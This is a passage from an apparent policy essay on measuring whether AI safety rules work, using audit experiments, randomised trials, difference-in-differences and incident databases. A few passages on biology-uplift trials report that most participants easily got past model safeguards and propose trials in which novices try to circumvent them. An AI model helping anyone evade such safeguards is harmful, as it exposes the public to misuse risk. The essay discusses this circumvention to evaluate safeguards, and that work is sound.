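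About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty control plants, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

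The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts in pollution, but many had been so far over the limit that they remained above it. These plants had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, and in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than 50 percent over. An evaluator who had chosen legal compliance as the main outcome would have missed the fall in pollution.

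The Gujarat results are a strong reason to check evaluators' work if developers choose and pay them under the hypothetical outside-testing rule. The state could assign evaluators at random, pay them from a levy on developers and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests.

The effect might be smaller in AI for two reasons. Auditors in Gujarat used standard instruments, but two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous, so a mismatch between their findings would be weaker evidence of cheating. The regulator in Gujarat was also willing to act, and had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. Honest reports on AI models would probably change companies' behaviour less if the companies expected nobody to act on them.

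### Experiments on developers and managers

Researchers can also randomise what individual people read. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that each posed an ethical problem. They told a randomly chosen group to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional society for computing. This group's decisions did not differ observably from the control group's.

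Information about regulation had more effect on managers. In *Does Information about AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than a thousand US managers and showed a random selection of them proposals for regulating AI. Those managers considered safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency more important than the control group did. They also intended to adopt less AI, and to spend more on AI strategy and less on staff training and software.

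The results may differ because a regulation carries penalties and a professional code usually does not, though the two studies also asked different questions of different people. Neither study observed what people did at work. A manager who has just read about a safety law can easily guess that they are supposed to prioritise safety, but may have forgotten the law when they next decide a budget. A code might also work slowly, through training and hiring, and reading it once cannot reproduce those effects. Experiments like these are best suited to comparing drafts of a requirement. For instance, they could test whether developers would hire a firm they partly own as their "outside" evaluator under one wording but not under another.

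### Trials of models and of safeguards

Most randomised trials in AI safety measure whether access to a model helps people do something dangerous. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a workshop paper from May 2026, sets out 33 guidelines for such trials. It advises researchers to publish their plan in advance, analyse participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, and monitor whether the control group is secretly using AI. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves research. The guidelines cover the effects of AI on people, but most of the advice also applies to studying the effects of standards on companies.

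The strictest guideline is to require a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the impact of AI. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect, and researchers usually accept 0.05. By the stricter threshold, the evidence that Gujarat's reform made auditors more honest is very strong, but the fall in pollution (about 0.03) and California's fall in injuries (about 0.01) would both be only suggestive. A regulator who waited for a reduction in harm to meet this threshold might wait a very long time, so it seems more useful as a warning against trusting one surprising result than as a condition for acting.

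It also requires large trials. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations if the likely effect is unknown. A trial needs about 170 to 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 0.005 level.

The Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory work related to making a virus, had about 76. It did well on most of the other guidelines. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the researchers registered the design before the novices started and the statistical plan before they learned who had been in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

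The main result depends on the nine people who completed all three main tasks, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without it. A rough 95 percent interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. This rules out the 15-point advantage that the median forecaster expected, but it does not show that AI made no difference, because a gain of 6 points would nearly double the success rate.

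Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used computer-based tasks and got a very different result from the laboratory trial. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The two trials used models of roughly the same generation, so the choice of outcome to measure probably explains much of the difference. A standard that limits biological help from AI would look urgent if judged by this trial but unnecessary if judged by the laboratory trial.

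Random assignment also does not explain why a treatment failed. Many people took the laboratory result as evidence that novices lacked hands-on skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) re-examined the notebooks and chat transcripts from one task, in which participants had to choose DNA fragments and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right fragments, of whom only 12 succeeded. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate among those who had a chance of succeeding was up to 41 percent, compared with 21 percent under the original count.

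Bad advice from the models was therefore a larger part of the problem than it had seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial's findings may be correct for mid-2025 models but a poor guide to current ones. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* argues that long trials do not fit companies' release schedules, and recommends running new trials every six months if possible. It says the main obstacle is a shortage of capable staff, more than cost.

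These trials randomised access to a model, but to evaluate a standard that requires safeguards, researchers would need to randomise the safeguards. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards. But no group used the same models without safeguards, so the study did not measure how much the safeguards reduced people's success.

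Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards, with Fable having additional ones for biology and cybersecurity. With Anthropic's help, researchers could test these extra safeguards by randomly giving novices Fable, Mythos or only the internet, and setting them harmless tasks that require similar skills to dangerous ones. If 10 percent succeeded with only the internet, 40 percent with Mythos and 15 percent with Fable, the model would raise the success rate by 30 percentage points and the extra safeguards would remove 25 of those points. Participants would also need time to try to get around the safeguards, because a determined attacker would try to do the same.

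Security researchers could do the same for hacking. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial for the UK AI Security Institute in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with AI tools. Adding a third group with a more restricted model would test a safeguard.

### Too few developers

California cannot add frontier developers to an experiment the way a trial can recruit more novices. Random assignment makes groups similar only on average, and a single draw among six companies can easily produce unbalanced groups. If a lottery splits them into two groups of three, the two largest have a 40 percent chance of being in the same group.

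An evaluator can calculate the p-value by listing every way the draw could have gone. Six developers can split three and three in 20 ways:

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

If the rule has no effect, each developer improves by the same amount whichever group it is in, so the three that improve most end up under the rule in one of the 20 possible draws. A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that the rule does harm, also counts the draw in which the three that improve least end up under the rule. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, even if the rule stopped every attack on the models of the three developers under it and nothing changed at the other three.

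| Developers | Split | Possible draws | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 6 and 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

An experiment with eight developers, the most that Brookings thought SB 53 would cover, could produce a conventionally significant result only if all four developers under the rule improved more than all four of the others. If the smallest improvement among the four under the rule fell just below the largest among the others, the p-value would rise from 2/70 to 4/70, or about 0.06. Reaching the guidelines' threshold of 0.005 would take at least eleven developers.

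Matching similar developers before random assignment makes the groups more alike but reduces the number of possible assignments. Eight developers in four pairs can be split in only 2⁴ = 16 ways, so the smallest possible p-value rises to 2/16, or about 0.13.

Repeating the draw helps much more. If the state drew new groups of three every six months for two years, there would be 20⁴ = 160,000 possible sequences. This could work for something the state can switch on and off, such as who pays the evaluator, but not for a rule that teaches developers better ways to find faults, because developers would still know those methods after moving to the control group.

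A rule may have worked even if the p-value is 0.10. If attacks became far less successful at all three developers under the rule and at none of the others, most people would reasonably take the result seriously. Drawing lots among the six developers would also stop the state from starting with the most cooperative ones, which is useful if the rule has to start with only some companies anyway.

### Randomising models, products or audits

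Six developers might have 60 products between them, which looks like a large enough sample. But if the lottery picks developers, products from the same company will tend to succeed or fail together. A standard formula gives the number of independent products that would carry the same information:

effective number = total products / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of products per developer, and r measures how similar one developer's products are to each other, from 0 (no more similar than products from different developers) to 1 (identical). If each developer has ten products and r is 0.5, the 60 products provide about as much information as 11 independent ones.

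Trials in education have the same difficulty. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) covered 2,379 university students but only 30 instructors. Across all courses, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.29 standard deviations. This is a large effect, but with so few instructors it was significant only at the 0.10 level.

Randomising models within each developer avoids this problem because every developer then appears in both groups, so differences between developers cancel out. But applying the rule to one model can affect another, which is called a spillover. Engineers who learn from an outside evaluator how to find a fault in one model will look for it in the next. If the rule makes a model 10 points safer and half of that improvement spreads to the developer's other models, the measured gap will be only 5 points.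 A developer could also move its best testers to the models under the rule. If those models gained 10 points and the others lost 4, the measured gap would be 14. The guidelines recommend randomising whole groups of people when spillovers are likely, but here those groups are the six developers.

Audits may be the most practical thing to randomise. For each new model, a lottery could decide whether the developer picks its evaluator or the state assigns one from a pool. A second team would then test every model to measure the share of serious faults that the first evaluator had missed. There could be dozens of audits within a few years. Spillovers would still be possible. Duflo and colleagues found tentative signs that audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old system once the colleges had started checking there too. Researchers would also need to measure separately whether better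 audits lead to safer models, as they did in Gujarat.

Developers can also randomise individual users, of whom they have millions. This works well for testing safeguards against common problems, such as bad medical advice. It works much less well for safeguards against building weapons, because hardly any users will try to build one and no responsible company would remove the safeguard for a random half of its customers. The company could instead compare its existing safeguard with a stricter one, but users blocked by the stricter one may switch to another company's model.

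### The effect of a part and the effect of the whole

The Gujarat reform changed four things at once, and Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each separately. They have some evidence on the bonus for accuracy, because it began only in the second year. The pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group when the bonus began. But they did not randomise when the bonus started, so another change at the same time could have contributed to the rise.

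To separate two components, researchers can use four groups: one gets neither, one gets both, and the other two get one each. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* reports an experiment with more than 1,000 students that separated the effects of access to ChatGPT from those of training in causal reasoning, and found that the two improved students' work in different ways. For a safety standard, the components might be outside testing and a duty to repair whatever the testers find. Imagine these success rates for attacks on the models in each group:

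| | No duty to repair | Duty to repair |
|---|---|---|
| No outside testing | 30% | 28% |
| Outside testing | 26% | 15% |

Outside testing alone lowers the rate by 4 points, and the duty to repair alone lowers it by 2. Together they lower it by 15, because each makes the other more useful. A legislature that saw only the separate trials might drop both. Duflo and colleagues make a similar argument about Gujarat, where a fixed fee without random assignment would have left plants free to shop for a lenient auditor. Separate trials can also overstate the combined effect. Two filters that block mostly the same attacks might each look valuable alone, although the second adds almost nothing to the first. With six or eight developers, each of the four groups would contain only one or two companies, so in practice only trials that randomise users, products or audits can separate components this way.

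Even a trial of a complete standard can miss effects that depend on how many companies it covers. The California study compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, and Levine acknowledged that it could not measure how the threat of inspection affected other workplaces. If that threat made the control workplaces safer too, the inspection programme as a whole prevented more injuries than the study found.

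A trial that applies an AI safety standard to half the industry might exaggerate the benefit or the cost of applying it to all of it. Criminals could move from the protected models to the unprotected ones, which would create a large gap in misuse between the two groups even if total misuse had not changed. Customers who dislike delays could also move, and the companies under the standard would lose business that they would have kept if all their competitors had faced the same delays. An evaluator can detect some of this shifting by tracking total misuse and sales across both groups, but would need an estimate of what those totals would have been without the trial, which random assignment does not provide.

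## Comparing adopters with non-adopters

When evaluators cannot randomly assign a standard, they have to compare organisations that adopted it with organisations that did not. Researchers use four designs to limit selection effects: matching, difference-in-differences, regression discontinuity and synthetic control. Each relies on an assumption that data can contradict but never fully confirm.

### Matching and difference-in-differences

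In matching, researchers pair each adopter with a non-adopter that resembled it before adoption, such as a plant of the same size in the same industry. Close pairs are hard to find when there are many characteristics to match, so researchers often pair firms with similar propensity scores instead. A firm's propensity score is its probability of adopting, given its recorded characteristics.

The evaluator assumes that the paired firms differ in nothing else that affects the outcome. But a plant might match its partner on every recorded characteristic and still have a new, safety-minded manager who would have reduced injuries without the standard. To check for such differences, the evaluator can compare adopters with their partners on something that the matching did not use and the standard could not have changed, such as injuries five years before adoption. If the adopters already had fewer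 injuries then, the matching has missed a relevant difference between the firms.

Difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed, uses this formula:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Suppose these are injuries per 100 workers, two years apart, at plants that gained a safety certificate in between and at plants that did not:

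| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified plants | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Uncertified plants | 12 | 11 | −1 |

The estimated effect is −3 − (−1) = −2, or two fewer injuries per 100 workers. Comparing only the later figures would give a gap of 4, but 2 of that was there from the start. Looking only at the certified plants would give a fall of 3, but injuries also fell by 1 at the other plants.

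The calculation assumes that the certified plants would also have improved by 1 without the certificate. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Evaluators can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If the certified plants had already gone from 13 to 10 in the previous two years while the others stayed at 12, the later fall of 3 could be the same trend continuing.

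The result can also depend on whether the evaluator compares numbers or percentages. Suppose injuries at the uncertified plants had fallen from 40 to 30. That would be a drop of 10, against 3 at the certified plants, so certification would look harmful. In percentages, injuries would have fallen by 30 percent at the certified plants and 25 percent at the others, so certification would look slightly helpful. AI developers differ enormously in size, so an evaluator should choose between numbers and percentages before seeing the data.

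### Safety certificates and workplace injuries

Of the standards that have been well studied, the most similar to ISO/IEC 42001 is OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard published in 1999 and later replaced by ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, OHSAS 18001 sets requirements for an organisation's management system rather than a maximum level of harm, and outside auditors certify the system.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) linked certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Using matching and difference-in-differences, the researchers estimated that certification then reduced cases by a further 20 percent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 percent.

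Toffel describes the method in BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. The team paired each of roughly 300 certified workplaces with a similar uncertified one and compared their records for several years before and after certification. BSI sells certification, and a single study of this size cannot support the word "proven" in the title.

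The E-value measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain such a result away. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend it for studies of AI incidents. For a risk ratio RR above 1:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A 20 percent reduction is a ratio of 0.8, or 1.25 when inverted, so E is 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25), or about 1.8. The hidden factor would have to make workplaces about 1.8 times as likely to seek certification and also cut their injuries by a factor of 1.8. Few factors have effects that large, though new management determined to improve safety might.

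The Danish evidence is much less favourable. In *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024) compared 805 workplaces that gained certification with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. Severe accidents were already 14 percent rarer among the adopters two years before certification and were 15 percent rarer at the three-year follow-up, a further reduction of only about 1 percent. The researchers found no decrease in reportable accidents as a whole.

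Without the earlier data, an evaluator could have attributed the full 15 percent to certification. Accredia and INAIL's *The effectiveness of accredited certifications for occupational health and safety management systems* (2024) reports a 22.6 percent lower accident rate for certified companies in Italy, but certification may not account for all of that difference either.

But the Danish estimate is not very precise. If we treat the two ratios as independent, a rough 95 percent interval for the change runs from an 18 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. An effect as large as the American one is therefore unlikely in Denmark, but the estimate is consistent with either a 10 percent reduction or none.

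*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury rate* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) compared three certified companies in Iran with three uncertified ones from 1999 to 2009 and found no significant effect. With only six companies, the study could have missed a large effect. At one certified company, the average injury rate fell from 15.9 per 100 workers to 4.9. But that company fails the parallel-trends check, because its rate had already fallen by 4.4 between 1999 and 2001, before it was certified in 2002, while the average at the uncertified companies fell by 1.2.

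### Why the certification studies disagree

Spanish data seem to contradict the finding that safer workplaces seek certification. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) analysed a survey of 5,147 firms and found that certification was more common in industries with more minor and serious accidents. In the metal industry, 42 percent of firms were certified and there were 112 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 29 percent and 18 accidents in public administration and education.

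Dangerous industries face more pressure to certify, but within an industry the safer firms may be the ones that do. In Spanish construction, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 186. The certified firms were also larger, and larger firms in the survey tended to have fewer minor accidents per employee. Comparing firms within construction would probably make certification look better than it is, while comparing industries would make it look worse.

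The Spanish survey cannot show what certification changed, because it collected data from each firm only once. It also relied on interviews with managers, who reported that 37 percent of the firms had a certificate. That share is surprisingly high for a sample in which most firms had fewer than 50 employees, so some managers may have been thinking of another safety system.

Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for the Danish result. Safer workplaces may have chosen certification, or workplaces may have become safer while preparing for it. If the improvement came during preparation, a baseline two years before certification is too late to capture the standard's full effect. Earlier data could help to settle this. A gap that had existed for ten years would suggest selection, while one that opened three years before certification would suggest preparation.

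Studies also measure different kinds of harm. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification Program*, McLeod and Macpherson (2024) examined a similar scheme in Alberta, Canada, comparing 14,377 certified firms with 11,338 others. They matched the firms on characteristics such as industry and size, as McLeod explains in *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*. Injuries that led to time off work fell by 14 percent more at certified firms, but disabling injuries fell by only 3 percent more.

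Alberta's count of disabling injuries includes workers who stay at work with modified duties. Certified firms may therefore have become better at both preventing injuries and keeping injured people at work. Keeping more injured people at work would not explain the American result, where cases with restricted duties also fell.

Record-keeping can also distort the results. Ghahramani and Summala suspect that some injuries in the Iranian companies went unrecorded, perhaps deliberately, especially after certification. If certified firms hide more injuries than others, certification will look more effective than it is.

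Firms with the same certificate can do very different amounts of work to earn it. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that many firms adopt the standard mainly for their image. Madsen, Kirkegaard and colleagues, in *Making occupational health and safety management systems 'work'*, review what makes the standard effective in some firms. McLeod and Macpherson found larger effects in transport, manufacturing and trade, and smaller ones under a version of the scheme for small employers. Certification probably prevents some injuries in some settings, but a certified firm's better record is poor evidence of how many it prevents.

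### Responsible Care

Frontier safety frameworks have more in common with Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989. A few disasters, above all the gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, had damaged the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* explains that every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained over 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

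King and Lenox describe two ways industry self-regulation can fail: companies with poor records may join to hide them, and members may formally adopt the codes without following them. They conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership in a self-regulation programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year.

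The Responsible Care study dealt with selection by using instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but affect the outcome only through joining. One was whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, since existing members had to adopt the programme or leave. This instrument fails if long-standing members would have polluted differently anyway, for example because they made different chemicals.

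The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable result for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. But after correcting for selection, the researchers estimated that the programme had cut members' accidents by 69 percent, from 4.31 to 1.32 per 100 plants a year. The result is significant only at the 10 percent level.

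The size of this estimate is hard to believe, because it implies that without the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members. The separate estimates are also inconsistent. Without the programme, the estimated rate of accidents related to its codes or to process safety was 6.70 per 100 plants, but the estimated rate for all accidents was only 4.31. The first rate cannot be higher than the second, since it covers a subset of the same accidents. The programme may still have prevented accidents, but the model does not reliably estimate how many.

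Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a plausible reason why a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Accidents cost a company money through liability and insurance, while cutting legal emissions often brings it no profit. Voluntary AI frameworks could likewise do more to prevent failures that hurt the developer than to prevent harm to other people. SB 53 adds penalties, which Responsible Care lacked, but still lets developers choose their own targets.

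### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, certifies that organisations have basic protections against cyberattacks, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. The government reports that organisations with these protections make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. This difference is far larger than any found in the workplace safety studies. The protections may have caused part of it, because they directly block common attacks.

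But the figure compares two groups of organisations that probably differed beforehand. For example, organisations that seek certification may already have competent IT staff. Insurance claims are also an imperfect measure of attacks. Smaller UK organisations can receive free cyber insurance with their certificate, so the certified group may include many firms that would not otherwise have bought a policy and are less used to claiming on one. The government's 2024 impact evaluation relied heavily on organisations' own views of the scheme, which are weak evidence of what would have happened without it. A better test would compare changes in successful attacks at newly certified organisations with changes at similar organisations that applied a year or two later.

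### Cutoffs and weighted comparisons

Regression discontinuity is useful when a rule has a cutoff. It compares firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, which should be nearly alike except that the rule binds only one group. Unionised workplaces may have differed from others in safety before they unionised, so Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace Safety Enforcement*, compared workplaces where a union barely won an election with workplaces where it barely lost.

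The design assumes that firms cannot control exactly which side of the line they land on, and that nothing else changes at the line. One warning sign is an unusual number of firms just below the line. Another is a jump at the line in something the rule could not have affected, such as the firms' accident records from before the rule existed.

Sometimes crossing the line only makes treatment more likely. US safety regulators, for example, have used injury-rate cutoffs to decide which workplaces to put on inspection lists, but a place on the list did not guarantee an inspection. The evaluator then divides one jump by the other:

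effect of an inspection = jump in injuries at the cutoff / jump in the share inspected

If workplaces just above the cutoff are 40 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it, and later have 0.8 fewer injuries per 100 workers, each inspection prevents about 2 injuries per 100 workers (0.8 / 0.4).

Synthetic control suits a standard that only one company or state has adopted. The evaluator combines several non-adopters in proportions that reproduce the adopter's past, then uses the combination to estimate what would have happened next. In this invented example, a developer adopts a standard after the third round of testing, and the figures are the percentage of attacks that succeed against each developer's models:

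| Round | Adopter | Developer A | Developer B | Half A, half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 36 | 44 | 28 | 36 |
| 3 | 33 | 40 | 26 | 33 |
| 4, after adoption | 22 | 36 | 24 | 30 |

The estimated effect is 22 − 30 = −8 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the combination would have kept tracking the adopter without the standard, and if the standard did not affect A or B. The close fit could be luck, since there were only three earlier rounds.

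A common check is to repeat the calculation for each non-adopter as if it had adopted the standard. If gaps of 8 points often appear among these developers, the original gap is weak evidence of an effect. Even if the standard had no effect, the real adopter would have a one in 20 chance of showing the largest gap with 19 comparison developers, and a one in six chance with five.

### State laws that start at different times

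Lane advises using difference-in-differences where the groups differ only because of some outside factor. The date a state's AI law takes effect comes closer to meeting this condition than a company's own decision to sign a commitment. Srivastava and Sah propose comparing places that start requiring human oversight of AI earlier with places that start later, but they leave the study to future research.

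This would not work well for frontier models, because developers generally sell the same model everywhere. Suppose SB 53 led a developer to make its model safer, which reduced serious incidents from 10 to 8 per million users in both California and Texas. The difference-in-differences estimate would be −2 − (−2) = 0, even though the law had prevented a fifth of the incidents. The evaluator would have to compare developers instead of states, which again leaves few companies to compare.

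State comparisons are more promising for laws about how organisations use AI. A hospital in one state can have a doctor review every AI recommendation while a hospital across the border does not, and there are thousands of hospitals to compare. Hospital chains that apply the strictest state's rule everywhere would still distort the comparison, so the evaluator should analyse them separately.

Different starting dates can distort the comparison if a law's effect grows over time. Suppose a law prevents 2 errors per 1,000 patients in its first year and 4 in its second, and State A's law starts a year before State B's. When B's law begins, errors in B fall by 2, but errors in A fall by another 2. Using A as the comparison therefore gives an estimated effect of zero. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing each state only with states that do not yet have the law, but they run out of comparisons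 as more states pass it.

Organisations may also change their practices before a law takes effect, as the Danish workplaces may have done before certification. For SB 53, an evaluator could measure such early changes by using a baseline from before the legislature debated the bill, but might then credit the law with voluntary frameworks that developers were already writing for other reasons.

A shock can also affect one group more than the other. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* estimated a larger reduction in injuries when COVID-19 claims were excluded. An evaluator of an AI law could similarly report results with and without OpenAI, since the Hugging Face break-in gave that company reasons to change besides the law.

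### Thresholds in AI law

SB 53 has two cutoffs that could be used for regression discontinuity: 10²⁶ computing operations for becoming a frontier developer and $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties. But so few companies are involved that there may be none just below or just above the revenue cutoff. An AI company's revenue can also grow so fast that it is near the cutoff for only a few months.

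Even with enough companies, the estimate would apply only near the cutoff. The law's effect on a company with $550 million in revenue would be weak evidence of its effect on Google. Several duties also begin at $500 million, so the design would measure their combined effect and could not separate the effect of the published framework from that of the reports on internal use.

The computing threshold has more potential because each developer trains many models, but it is easier to avoid. Few companies would turn away customers to keep their revenue below $500 million, but a developer without a model above the computing threshold could stop a training run at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

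Evaluators can check whether developers are steering models below the law's threshold by counting the models just above and just below it. Suppose 12 new models fall slightly below the threshold and 3 slightly above. If each model were equally likely to land on either side, the chance of 12 or more falling below would be about 1.8 percent. That pattern would suggest steering, and the models below the threshold would no longer be a fair comparison for those above it. Steering would also be an effect of the law, and whether it made anyone safer would depend on how dangerous the slightly smaller models were.

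Developers that already have a model above the threshold may apply the same safety practices to their smaller models. The comparison would then show little effect even if the law had improved the safety of both.

Srivastava and Sah suggest the EU AI Act's tiers of oversight as another possible discontinuity. This seems less promising, because a system falls into the high-risk tier mainly according to its use. A tool for screening job applicants and a music recommender are in different tiers because they do different things, so there are no systems just below a threshold to compare with those just above it. Their other suggestion, rules that require human review above a set risk score or transaction value, fits the design much better, because a bank might process thousands of transactions on either side of the threshold.

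### Signatories and certified organisations

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which gives evaluators one prominent non-signatory to study. They could use synthetic control in reverse, combining signatories to match Meta's past record and then checking whether Meta falls behind that combination. With seven suitable signatories, the smallest possible p-value would be one in eight, or about 0.13. Any change in Meta's strategy at the same time would look like an effect of not signing.

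Meta still has to obey the AI Act, so the comparison would measure only what the Code adds to the law. A small difference between Meta and the companies that signed the Code would not mean that EU regulation had failed.

The White House commitments offered a slightly better opportunity, because companies signed at different times. The later companies could have served as a comparison until they signed. But the second group joined within months of the first, too soon for most safety practices to change, and Apple was then the only one of the sixteen that had not signed. Apple also develops fewer frontier models than OpenAI or Google, so its safety practices were unlikely to follow the same trend as theirs.

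ISO/IEC 42001 has enough potential adopters for a comparison, because many companies other than AI developers can adopt it. No study of its outcomes appears to exist, which is consistent with what Lane found for AI standards generally. The standard is only about three years old, whereas the American study of OHSAS 18001 used two decades of certification records.

Certification bodies could supply the dates when organisations were certified, but comparable data on outcomes would be harder to get. The workplace studies could use injury records that covered both certified and uncertified firms, whereas organisations do not report AI failures as systematically.

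A difference-in-differences study with two equal groups would need roughly 2,500 incidents in total, counted before and after certification, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent reduction in incidents. This assumes that incidents happen independently, and the study would need more if many organisations shared a model with the same faults. A study could start with narrower outcomes that every organisation can measure in the same way, such as how many days it takes to fix a reported fault.

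## Records of incidents and harm

AI has no equivalent of workplace injury records, so evaluators have to combine public databases, confidential reports to governments, companies' disclosures, and reports of flaws. Each of these sources misses different incidents.

### Public databases

The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes real-world "harms or near harms" from AI. Anyone can submit a report, and the editors also look for incidents. The database numbers its entries in the order they are added and had reached number 1828 by mid-November 2026.

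| Period | New entries | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

The table counts entries by when editors added them, not by when the incidents happened, so the two-thirds rise doesn't show that incidents became more common after SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against reading clusters of entries as measures of how often harm occurs. The batch from May to July contains many entries from Kosovo because Atherton noticed election deepfakes there and searched the local press for older cases. Only 41 of the first 122 incidents in that batch are dated within those three months, and one dates from 2020.

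According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), the totals for past years also keep changing. Editors have had less time to find last month's incidents than those from 2023, so the latest period looks better than it will later. An evaluator can correct for this by counting only the incidents in each period that entered the database within six months of happening.

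The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to scan the news, and it listed about 17,629 events in September 2026. Many are "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not done so. One hazard the software recorded on 12 September was the news that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to slow development for safety reasons. A standard that prompted more discussion of AI risk could therefore raise the total without any change in harm.

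Even people who read the same reports disagree about how bad an incident was. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts rated the severity of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The tracker uses a language model to rate incidents, and MIT plans to rerate the whole database with a newer one. Rerating every incident is the right approach, because a change of model could look like a change in harm if the new model rated only new incidents.

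### Reports that the law requires

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Members of the public can report them through the same confidential portal (linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The act exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and outsiders will get only an annual summary. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

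The summary will be anonymous and aggregated, so evaluators will not be able to compare large developers with small ones, or one company's record before and after it changed its framework. The text of the act in AGORA requires the reporting form to cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not require the form to cover how widely the model was being used.

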